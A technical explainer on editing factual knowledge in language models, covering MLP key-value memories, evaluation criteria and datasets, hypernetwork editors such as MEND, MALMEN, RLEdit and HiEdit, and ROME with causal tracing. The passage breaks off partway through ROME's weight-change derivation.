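# Editing factual knowledge in language models

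## What it means to edit a fact in a language model

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, changes particular facts in a trained language model without retraining it. A model's training text ends at some date, so some of the facts it learned become outdated. Developers can train a new model on newer text, but this is expensive. They can also fine-tune the old model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples, but this risks erasing other things it learned. Editing methods aim to change one fact while leaving the model's behavior otherwise the same. Most of them require access to the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

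A model whose training text ends in 2024 continues the prompt "The president of the United States is" with "Joe Biden", but since January 2025 the right answer has been Donald Trump. A successful edit changes the answer to this prompt and to any rewording of it. It also changes answers that depend on the new fact, such as the party of the sitting president. It should leave other answers unchanged, such as who the president of France is, what the capital of the United States is, and who was US president in 2022.

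### From the prompt to the answer

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt about the president comes to about seven. Each token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and a stack of layers revises these vectors one layer at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$ as

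$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP layer. Both add to the earlier hidden state, and neither replaces it.

Attention moves information between positions, so the hidden state of "States" takes in information from "United" just before it. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The MLP layer, by contrast, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token, here "is", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Joe" gets the highest probability.

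Editing research concentrates on the MLP layer. It consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity $\sigma$ between them. Writing $x$ for the normalized vector that enters the layer,

$$k = \sigma(W_1 x), \qquad m = W_2 k .$$

The middle vector $k$ is longer than the hidden state, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The second equation is equivalent to $m = \sum_j k_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_2$, so the output is a sum of fixed vectors weighted by the entries of $k$.

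Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpreted this form as a memory in which each row of the first matrix is a key that detects a pattern in the preceding text, and the matching column of the second matrix is a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, found the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to describe what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in layer 6 responded to military texts ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to texts about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly tracked surface features, such as a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers tracked topics.

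The evidence on the values was thinner. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was also the next word in the fragment that activated the key most. This almost never happened in the first ten layers. In the upper layers the rate rose to about 3.5%, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Single cells usually didn't determine a layer's top word either. A typical input activated hundreds of cells per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every cell in it. All this evidence is correlational and comes from one model of 247 million parameters. It makes it plausible that these layers work as a memory, but it doesn't show that a fact is stored in any one cell.

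Meng and colleagues therefore read the layer differently, and most later work on editing has followed them. For them the key is the whole vector $k$ that enters the second matrix, and the value is the whole vector $v = W_2 k$ that the matrix returns; this is the sense that "key" and "value" have from here on. Any matrix can store pairs of this kind. Suppose the keys $k_1, k_2, \dots$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Then the matrix

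$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top} \quad\text{gives}\quad W k_j = v_j$$

for every stored pair. If the keys overlap, the answer picks up a disturbance:

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i^{\top} k_j)\, v_i .$$

In practice, some keys must overlap. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, $k$ had 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 keys could be at right angles to one another, and ordinary text produces far more distinct contexts. A matrix can therefore fit all its pairs only approximately, by least squares. Changing its output for one key also changes its output for other keys that point in a similar direction, which is the basic reason an edit can leak.

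In the president example, the key is the vector $k$ at "States", the last token of the subject. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this position as the one that has worked best in experiments. An editor of this kind looks for a value $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Donald Trump". The residual is the difference $v^* - W_2 k$ between this target value and the value the matrix now returns, and the edit has to write this residual into the weights.

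### The request and its scope

Most researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, an edit to the outdated fact (United States, president, Joe Biden) replaces the object with Donald Trump. Since a language model takes text as input, the editor receives an edit request consisting of a prompt $x$, such as "The president of the United States is", and the new answer $y$, "Donald Trump".

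Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, state the aim by dividing all other prompts into two groups. Those in the scope of the edit should receive the new answer, and those outside it should receive whatever the model answered before. Writing $f$ for the original model and $f'$ for the edited one,

$$f'(x') = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x' \text{ is in scope} \\ f(x') & \text{if } x' \text{ is out of scope.} \end{cases}$$

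The definition doesn't fully capture how facts change. A bare triple has no date, so an editor can't tell from it that "Who was the president in 2022?" is outside the scope of an edit to the current president. The vice president is a harder case, because that office changed on the same day but the new vice president's name doesn't follow from the new president's. Under the definition, the edited model should keep giving the wrong answer, "Kamala Harris", until someone submits a second request.

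### Four criteria

Researchers can't test every prompt, so they test samples. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of edit requests, $\mathcal{N}$ a set of rephrased prompts, $\mathcal{O}$ a set of unrelated prompts, and $\mathcal{P}$ a set of prompts whose answers depend on the edited facts. Each prompt in $\mathcal{D}$, $\mathcal{N}$ and $\mathcal{P}$ is paired with the answer that would be correct after the edit. Let $f(x)$ be the model's most probable answer to $x$. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the set.

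| Criterion | Formula | Test prompt | Answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{1}[f'(x)=y]$ | The president of the United States is | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Generalization | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{N}}\,\mathbb{1}[f'(x)=y]$ | Who is the current president of the United States? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Locality | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{O}}\,\mathbb{1}[f'(x)=f(x)]$ | The president of France is | Emmanuel Macron | Emmanuel Macron |
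| Portability | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{P}}\,\mathbb{1}[f'(x)=y]$ | Which party does the current president of the United States belong to? | Democratic | Republican |

Locality compares the edited model's answers with the original model's, whereas the other three measures compare them with a correct answer. A model that wrongly named the president of France before the edit therefore scores well on locality if it makes the same mistake afterwards.

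Yao and colleagues added the last criterion, portability, in 2023 because the rephrasings then in use often changed only a few words, and a model can handle those without using the new fact. They test portability in three ways. The first replaces the subject with an alias ("the USA"). The second reverses the relation and asks which country Donald Trump is president of. The third adds a reasoning step, as the question about the president's party does. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey that uses nearly the same question, says the original model must already know the linking facts for both the old and the new object, here that Biden is a Democrat and Trump a Republican. Otherwise a wrong answer could come from a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a failed edit. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues asked the unedited model for the linking fact about the new object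 and dropped the cases where it failed. Changes in related facts that follow from an edit are also called ripple effects.

Researchers still use the same four criteria, and *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines them with almost identical formulas. But the formulas don't specify how to obtain the model's answer, and many published scores were computed with teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each token.

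### One edit, a batch or a sequence

In single editing, the researcher applies one edit, tests the model, and restores the original weights before the next case. Yao and colleagues describe this as the default procedure of the early literature. A reliability of 99% over a thousand cases is then an average over a thousand separate models with one edit each, and it doesn't measure how one model performs after all thousand edits.

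Batch editing puts them there together, in one computation that takes all the requests into account at once. This suits someone who has collected a list of corrections. Sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, applies edits one after another as they arrive, so that each starts from the weights the previous one left behind. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, write it as

$$f_t = \mathrm{Edit}(f_{t-1},\, x_t,\, y_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, N .$$

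After step $N$, the model must still give the new answer for every earlier request, and on unrelated prompts it must still agree with $f_0$, the model before any edit. If it were compared only with the model from the previous step, small shifts could add up unnoticed. An operator can also combine sequential and batch editing, for example by collecting requests and applying them as a batch every week.

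### The zsRE and CounterFact datasets

Most of the test cases come from two datasets. The older, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is a 2017 collection of questions and answers that researchers later adapted for editing. Meng and colleagues built the other, CounterFact, for their 2022 paper, and it has 21,919 records. The table shows a record from each. The zsRE example comes from Yao and colleagues, who added the last line to the dataset.

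| Part of the record | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | What university did Watts Humphrey attend? | Pierre Curie's area of work is |
| Old answer | Trinity College | physics |
| New answer | University of Michigan | medicine |
| Test of generalization | The question reworded by translating it into another language and back | Pierre Curie's expertise is |
| Test of locality | A question on some other topic, from the Natural Questions dataset | Robert A. Millikan's area of work is |
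| Further test | Which city did Watts Humphrey live in during his university studies? (Ann Arbor, no longer Dublin) | Free text continuing from "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" |

The new answer in the Curie example is deliberately false, since Curie was a physicist. If an edit inserts a true fact, the model may have already stored it, at least partly, so a correct answer afterward doesn't show that the edit worked. In tests by Meng and colleagues, the unedited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already scored 22.2% on the zsRE edit prompts. CounterFact instead inserts false statements to which the model initially gives low probability, so that success can't come from prior knowledge.

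The protection is good but not complete, because the original CounterFact score is more lenient than the reliability formula above. It counts an edit as a success when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third answer is more probable than both. Even the unedited GPT-2 XL scores 22.2%, and the larger GPT-J 16.3%, because they sometimes rank the false object above the true one. Yao and colleagues point out that it is also hard to write a sensible reversed question about a false fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome.

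The bigger difference between the datasets is in their locality prompts. In zsRE these can be about any fact. In CounterFact they are about neighbours of the subject that share its original object, as Millikan shares Curie's field, physics. An edit is most likely to affect such neighbours by mistake. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL on each new fact, the locality score fell from 24.2% to 23.2% on zsRE and from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact. Yao and colleagues found a still wider gap on GPT-J for T-Patcher, an editor that adds one trained neuron to the last MLP layer for each mistake. Its locality was 96% on zsRE and 8% on CounterFact. A locality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. Researchers still use zsRE even though it is easier, and in 2026 Fang and colleagues ran sequences of up to 50,000 edits on it.

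### Four families of methods

Nearly all the methods fall into four families, though researchers divide them in slightly different ways. For example, Ren and colleagues separate methods that add trainable parameters from those that keep an external store, while Liu and colleagues group both under methods that preserve the original weights.

Trained editors use a second network, called a hypernetwork, which learns from many example edits to predict the weight change for a new request. Closed-form weight updates, also known as locate-then-edit methods, use a formula to compute the change to selected weight matrices, usually the second matrix of one or more MLP layers. External memories leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately, to be looked up when a query arrives. Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the edit requests, often updating only a few layers.

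## Networks trained to predict weight changes (from 2020)

Fine-tuning a model on a single correction is a simple form of editing. It computes the gradient of the loss on the new answer, which is the direction in weight space that raises this loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Because this computation uses only that one prompt, the new answer may not carry over to rewordings, and other answers may change too. Trained editors use the same gradient, but they first go through a training stage in which a program makes many practice edits, tests each one on other prompts, and adjusts the editor to reduce the errors. Researchers call this meta-learning because the system learns how to make updates.

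### A model trained to accept edits

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, applied this training to the model itself. The edit is then plain gradient descent. Suppose a classifier with weights $\theta$ should assign the label $y^*$ to the input $x$. The quantity

$$\ell_e(\theta) = \max_y \log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

is positive as long as another label is more probable, and reaches zero when $y^*$ comes first. The editor repeats the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_e(\theta)$ until that happens or until it runs out of steps (ten in their first experiments). Call the resulting weights $\hat\theta$.

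This inner loop sits inside an outer one, which trains $\theta$ to minimize

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta) + c_{\text{edit}} \max\big(0, \ell_e(\hat\theta)\big) + c_{\text{loc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_{\hat\theta}(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

The first term is the loss on the model's ordinary task. The second is positive when an edit hasn't succeeded within the allowed steps. The third uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalize changed predictions on other inputs $x'$. Every inner step is differentiable, so backpropagation can run through the whole edit and compute how the starting weights should change. Training moves $\theta$ to a point from which short edits have little effect on other predictions.

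Most of the tests used images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to an image classifier, each assigning a random label to one test picture. With a conventionally trained network and the best optimizer they tried, an edit shifted the error rate on the test set by 1.77 percentage points on average. Editable training reduced this to 0.86 points and left the error before any edit at 6.3%. Raising $c_{\text{loc}}$ tenfold reduced the shift to 0.65 points but raised the unedited network's error to 7.2%. Their one language experiment used a transformer that translates German into English. Editable training reduced the average loss in translation quality per edit from 0.76 to 0.17 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations, while quality before editing stayed at 34.8.

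The method only helps people who can train the model themselves, because the outer loop changes $\theta$ before anyone requests an edit and needs data for the original task. Starting from a pretrained network takes less time. For the larger ImageNet collection, Sinitsin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained classifiers in under 48 hours on one graphics processor. But this still required more training on the original data, and the new model's predictions could differ from the old model's before the first edit.

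### A separate network that produces the edit

In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a hypernetwork called KnowledgeEditor. The language model's weights stay frozen during this training, so its behavior doesn't change until someone applies an edit.

KnowledgeEditor takes the prompt, the old answer and the new answer as text. A recurrent network compresses them into one vector, from which small networks compute a change for each weight matrix $W$:

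$$\Delta W = g\,\big(A \odot \nabla_W L + B\big).$$

Here $\nabla_W L$ is the fine-tuning gradient, $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can switch off the change to a matrix. $A$ rescales the gradient and $B$ adds an offset. Both are as large as $W$, but each is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so the hypernetwork outputs only four vectors and one number per matrix. De Cao and colleagues also tried a version without the gradient and found that it trained far too slowly.

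De Cao and colleagues train the hypernetwork to make the new answer probable while keeping the KL divergence between the model's old and new outputs on other prompts below a limit, which they tighten as the practice edits succeed. Constrained fine-tuning, proposed by other researchers in 2020, instead limited the distance between old and new weights, but a small change in the weights can alter many answers. When De Cao and colleagues trained their hypernetwork with a limit on weight distance, it preserved only 45% of the other predictions on a fact-checking task, compared with 98% with the limit on outputs.

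The tests covered two small models, BERT-base fine-tuned to label claims as true or false and BART-base fine-tuned to answer zsRE questions. On zsRE, KnowledgeEditor reached 94.7% reliability and 86.5% generalization to machine-generated rewordings, and left 98.7% of the other predictions unchanged. Adding rewordings to its training raised generalization to 91.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all layers reached 100% reliability and 97.8% generalization but preserved only 67.6% of the other predictions.

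### MEND and the two factors of a gradient

KnowledgeEditor did not scale to larger models. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) proposed MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which works directly on the gradient. A gradient has as many entries as the weight matrix, so a network that took all of them as input would be enormous. MEND avoids this by using the simple form of the gradient for a single token.

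Take a linear layer $z = Wu$, where $u$ is the vector that enters the matrix. For the second matrix of an MLP layer, $u$ is the key and $z$ the value. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects only the output entry $z_i$, and does so in proportion to $u_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i u_j, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \nabla_W L = \delta u^{\top}.$$

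The vectors $u$ and $\delta$ therefore contain all the information in the gradient for that token. With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products, one for each token.

MEND joins $u$ and $\delta$ into one long vector, passes it through a small network, and splits the result into two new vectors $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$. The edited matrix is

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_i \tilde\delta_i \tilde u_i^{\top},$$

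with a learned step size $\alpha$. For any other key $u'$, one term of this sum changes the returned value by $-\alpha(\tilde u^{\top}u')\tilde\delta$. The first vector therefore determines which keys the edit affects, and the second determines how their values move. Plain fine-tuning always uses the original $u$, so the edit leaks to similar keys. MEND can learn to choose a $\tilde u$ that overlaps less with the keys of unrelated prompts.

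The gradient for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. A single linear layer that took all of them as input and returned two vectors of length 4,096 would need $2 \times 4096^3$ weights, about 137 billion. A linear layer that takes only $u$ and $\delta$ has 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, so it needs about 67 million. MEND reduces this further by writing each of its two layers as a product of two thin matrices. At rank 100, for example, the two layers together have about 3.3 million weights. Matrices of the same shape also share one editor network, with a few separate scaling parameters for each edited layer.

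Before training, MEND's network passes its normalized inputs through unchanged, so learning starts close to an ordinary gradient step. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw an edit request $(x_e, y_e)$, a rephrased version $(x'_e, y'_e)$, and an unrelated prompt $x_{\text{loc}}$.
2. Compute the gradient for the request, transform it, and apply the change to the language model.
3. Compute the loss
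$$L = -c_e \log p_{\tilde W}(y'_e \mid x'_e) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_W(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}}) \,\|\, p_{\tilde W}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big), \qquad c_e = 0.1 .$$
4. Update the editor's own weights to reduce this loss, and restore the language model.

The first term measures success on the rewording, so MEND is trained directly to generalize. Training takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

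Mitchell and colleagues tested four larger models on two tasks. In one, the editor had to make the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten given tokens. The other task was zsRE. Their success rate averages reliability and generalization.

| Model | Task | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Wikipedia text | 55% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Wikipedia text | 80% | 1% | 88% |
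| T5-XL, 2.8 billion | zsRE | 58% | 3% | 88% |
| T5-XXL, 11 billion | zsRE | 87% | 4% | 89% |

Editable Neural Networks needed too much memory to run at this size. On distilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, it scored 93% to MEND's 86%. MEND clearly beat plain fine-tuning on the first three models but led by only two points on the largest, which is weak support for the paper's claim that no other method edits models of that size effectively. MEND also damaged GPT-J less than fine-tuning did. Perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well, went up by 0.031 with MEND and by 0.125 with fine-tuning.

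Some edits also change related facts that should stay the same. A small T5 model edited to give Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico also gave him as vice president. Another model, edited to answer that Opel makes the Astra, then answered that Opel makes the Volkswagen Golf. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to the unrelated prompts used in training, which they drew at random and which rarely resemble the edited fact. Training therefore includes few closely related facts that the editor must distinguish from the edited one.

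KnowledgeEditor could change any matrix, and in BART it mostly changed the attention matrices that determine how much each token attends to the others. MEND, by contrast, worked better on MLP layers, with 88% success on GPT-J compared with 54% when it edited attention. Mitchell and colleagues note that MLP layers also contain most of the parameters, so the difference isn't clear evidence about where facts are stored.

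### Why a trained editor fails on an edited model

During training, MEND always receives gradients from the unedited model and adds its change to the unedited weights. Once an edit has been made, the model produces slightly different keys and gradients, and the next change is applied to weights MEND was not trained on. MEND's loss also has no term for preserving earlier edits. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) describes KnowledgeEditor as strongly tied to the original parameters for this reason. In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) say that such editors overfit to the model's current state and allow only a few updates before they need retraining.

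Small changes to the original weights do little harm. De Cao and colleagues trained KnowledgeEditor only for single updates, but when they applied it several times to requests that had failed on the first attempt, reliability on zsRE rose from 94.7% to 99.2%. Over a long sequence of edits, the changes add up. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used MEND to apply 8,000 zsRE edits, one after another, to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The edited model scored zero on both the edits and unrelated questions, a case of model collapse.

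### MALMEN: one change for a whole batch

Applying all edits together to the unedited model can avoid part of the problem. MEND does this by adding up its predicted weight changes, but its success rate falls as the batch grows. Mitchell and colleagues' table gives rates on BART-base of 98% for one edit, 89% for 25 and 67% for 125, though their text gives 96% for 25.

Tan and colleagues kept MEND's network architecture but replaced the addition. Suppose the hypernetwork predicts the change $S_j$ for token $j$, whose key is $u_j$. This is meant to shift the value for that key by $d_j = S_j u_j$. Once all changes are added together, the value for key $u_i$ shifts by

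$$\sum_j S_j u_i = d_i + \sum_{j \neq i} S_j u_i ,$$

and the second part is interference from the other edits. If two tokens have the same key and need the same shift $d$, for instance, adding their changes produces $2d$. Large changes for different keys can also cancel one another.

Their editor, MALMEN, looks for a single matrix $S$ that produces all the intended shifts as closely as possible. With the keys as columns of $U$ and the shifts as columns of $D$, it solves the least-squares problem

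$$\min_S \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2, \qquad S^* = D U^{\top}\big(U U^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} .$$

In the example with two identical keys, the solution shifts the value by almost exactly $d$ when $\lambda$ is small. MALMEN learns $\lambda$, and the term containing it keeps $S$ small and ensures that the inverse exists.

Large batches also need a lot of memory, because MEND's training must keep intermediate results for every token of every edit. MALMEN splits the backward pass into two steps. It first computes how the loss depends on the edited matrices, a result whose size doesn't grow with the number of edits, and then trains the hypernetwork on the tokens in portions. Tan and colleagues edited thousands of facts at once in models from BERT-base to GPT-J. They report that MALMEN handled hundreds of times more facts than MEND and did better than MEMIT, a closed-form batch editor. However,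 a second batch must still start from weights that the first has changed.

### RLEdit and HiEdit: training on sequences

*Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced RLEdit, which trains the hypernetwork on sequences of edits and describes the task in the terms of reinforcement learning. The state consists of the current weights $W_{t-1}$ and the next request. The action is the weight change $\Delta W_t$, and the reward is the negative of a loss, which Wang and colleagues write in the form

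$$L_t = \eta\|\Delta W_t\|^2 + \sum_{i=t-q}^{t} \mu^{t-i}\Big[-\log p_{W_t}(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{W_{t-1}}(\cdot \mid \tilde x_i)\,\|\,p_{W_t}(\cdot \mid \tilde x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The sum covers the current request and the previous $q$ requests, with less weight on older ones, and $\tilde x_i$ is an unrelated prompt. *UltraEdit* (2025) calls the use of earlier requests memory backtracking. The first term discourages large changes.

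The old weights and the change fully determine the new weights, so the setup has none of the random transitions found in many reinforcement-learning problems. The main difference from MEND is that the hypernetwork trains on weights that its own earlier edits have altered, and its loss rises when it overwrites a recent edit. *EMSEdit* (2025), which presents a later editor of this kind, credits this framework with making sequential editing possible. A remaining weakness in the formula is that the KL term compares the model with its state one edit earlier, so a slow drift from the original model adds little to the loss at any single step.

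Once trained, RLEdit works much like MEND. It computes the gradient for a request, passes it through a small network, and adds the result to the weights. Developers can also use its training scheme with other hypernetworks.

RLEdit changes the same set of layers for every fact. Wang and colleagues' HiEdit adds a second hypernetwork that selects the layers for each request. It takes the two gradient vectors from every candidate layer, scores each layer, and keeps a fixed number with the highest scores (half of the candidates in their experiments). A MEND- or MALMEN-type network then computes changes for those layers only. The selection network's reward is the difference between the result with the selected layers and the result with all the candidates.

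The 8,000-edit test on Llama-3-8B compared the whole line of editors on zsRE:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Unrelated questions | Earliest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| MEND | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MALMEN | 5.1% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| RLEdit | 81.4% | 79.5% | 42.7% | 70.7% |
| HiEdit | 82.1% | 80.0% | 48.4% | 75.2% |

This test puts MALMEN at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for batches of edits. The large gain comes from training on sequences. The choice of layers adds little to reliability on this model, but on Gemma-2-9B it raised reliability from 69.1% to 82.1%. The column for unrelated questions can't measure agreement with the unedited model, because that model would then score 100%. The rise from 38.6% to 48.4% therefore means that many unrelated answers also changed, even if more are now correct.

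To test whether the choice of layers matters, Wang and colleagues selected layers at random. Reliability stayed at 80 to 81%, but the score on unrelated questions fell to between 30% and 34%. Choosing the right layers thus seems to protect other knowledge more than it helps insert the new fact. HiEdit picked layer 13 in over 88% of 2,000 cases. It tended to pick layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about disease, though this comparison rests on only 32 examples.

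In runs of up to 20,000 edits, the other editors' scores on most of six general language tests dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. HiEdit scored close to the unedited model on most of the tests after 10,000 edits and still performed well after 20,000. Its results on CounterFact were much weaker. After 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, its reliability was 66.5% by the lenient CounterFact score. When the new answer had to be the model's top choice, reliability was 31.7% and generalization was 22.4%, and the score on unrelated prompts fell from 21.7% before editing to 10.8%.

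## Rewriting one fact with a rank-one update (2022)

Unlike trained editors, which first need many practice edits, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022, computes the new weights of a single matrix with a formula. The edit is "rank-one" because the change to the matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector. The formula works on any matrix that maps keys to values, so Meng and colleagues first had to choose which matrix to edit and which token should supply the key. They based this choice on a method called causal tracing.

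### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much each hidden state contributes to a correct answer. It uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less probable.
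3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but puts back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The later layers then continue from there as usual.

Let $P_*[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ is the amount by which restoring it raises this probability:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{restored } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

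Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the states that matter for the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, using ten noise samples for each. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state at the subject's last token raised it by an average of up to 8.7 percentage points, at layer 15 of 48 (a number in the paper's appendix implies 6.5 points instead). Restoring states in the top layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model's answer is computed there. The strong effect in the middle layers, several tokens before the answer, was a new finding.

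To find out which part of these layers was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighboring layers together. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLP layers and 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect.

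In a further test, they restored a hidden state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this pattern. The lower states therefore seem to matter mainly because MLP layers further up process them.

Meng and colleagues proposed an explanation of these results. When the model recalls a fact, the middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject at its last token and add stored information about it. Attention in the upper layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, in which case changing one matrix would be enough to edit a fact.

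The pattern is an average, and some facts don't fit it. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". The larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) gave similar maps, though attention in their first layers mattered more.

The maps also depend on how the researcher corrupts the subject. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) replaced the noise with a similar subject, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. On 145 pairs of prompts, the clear MLP peak near layer 16 of GPT-2 XL mostly disappeared, whereas with noise it was two to five times as high. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noisy vectors are unlike anything in the model's training and disrupt how it normally works, though they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. They also found that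 restoring several layers together gives a sharper peak than adding up the effects of single layers.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) reports that researchers had largely stopped using noise for this purpose by then, partly because the model can still answer correctly when the noise level is slightly lower. The evidence for the middle MLP layers is therefore weaker than the first maps suggested.

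### Finding the key and the target value

ROME changes the second MLP matrix in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, this is layer 18, near the center of the MLP effect. In the president example, the subject $s$ is "United States", and its last token is "States".

The key at "States" varies with the words before it, and the edit should work in any context. ROME therefore places several short prefixes $x_j$ in front of the subject, reads the key at the subject's last token each time, and takes the average:

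$$k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s).$$

The language model generates the prefixes. The main text mentions 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens each, while the appendix describes ten with 5 tokens and ten with 10 tokens. Leaving out the prefixes lowered the overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, and using more or longer ones made almost no difference.

The key depends only on the subject. The relation and the new answer enter through the target value $v$, which ROME finds by gradient descent with all the weights frozen. It treats the vector that the MLP layer returns at "States" as a free variable $z$ and adjusts it to minimize

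$$L(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\big(o^* \mid x_j + p\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

Here $P$ is the original model's probability distribution, $P_z$ is the distribution when $z$ replaces the normal MLP output, $p$ is the edit prompt, and $o^*$ is the new answer. The first term makes "Donald Trump" probable after each prefix. The second penalizes any change in how the model continues the prompt $p'$, "United States is a". The search takes at most 20 steps, and its result is $v$.

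The second term is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where an edit to one property changes what kind of thing the subject is. It doesn't always succeed. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that Microsoft had developed the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game in one sample as a standard for Microsoft Office. The term also covers only what the model is likely to write after "is a", so it doesn't directly protect other facts about the subject, such as the capital when the subject is the United States.

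### Deriving the weight change

The matrix $W$ must now return $v$ for the key $k$, while its outputs for ordinary keys should change as little as possible. Let the columns of $K$ be a large sample of ordinary keys, and let $W' = W + \Delta$ be the edited matrix. The problem is

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - WK\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W'k = v .$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) states ROME's objective in this form, which compares $W'K$ with $WK$. Meng and colleagues instead compared $W'K$ with a set of stored values $V$, and assumed that $W$ was already the best least-squares fit to those values. Both versions lead to the same formula, but the 2024 version doesn't need that assumption.

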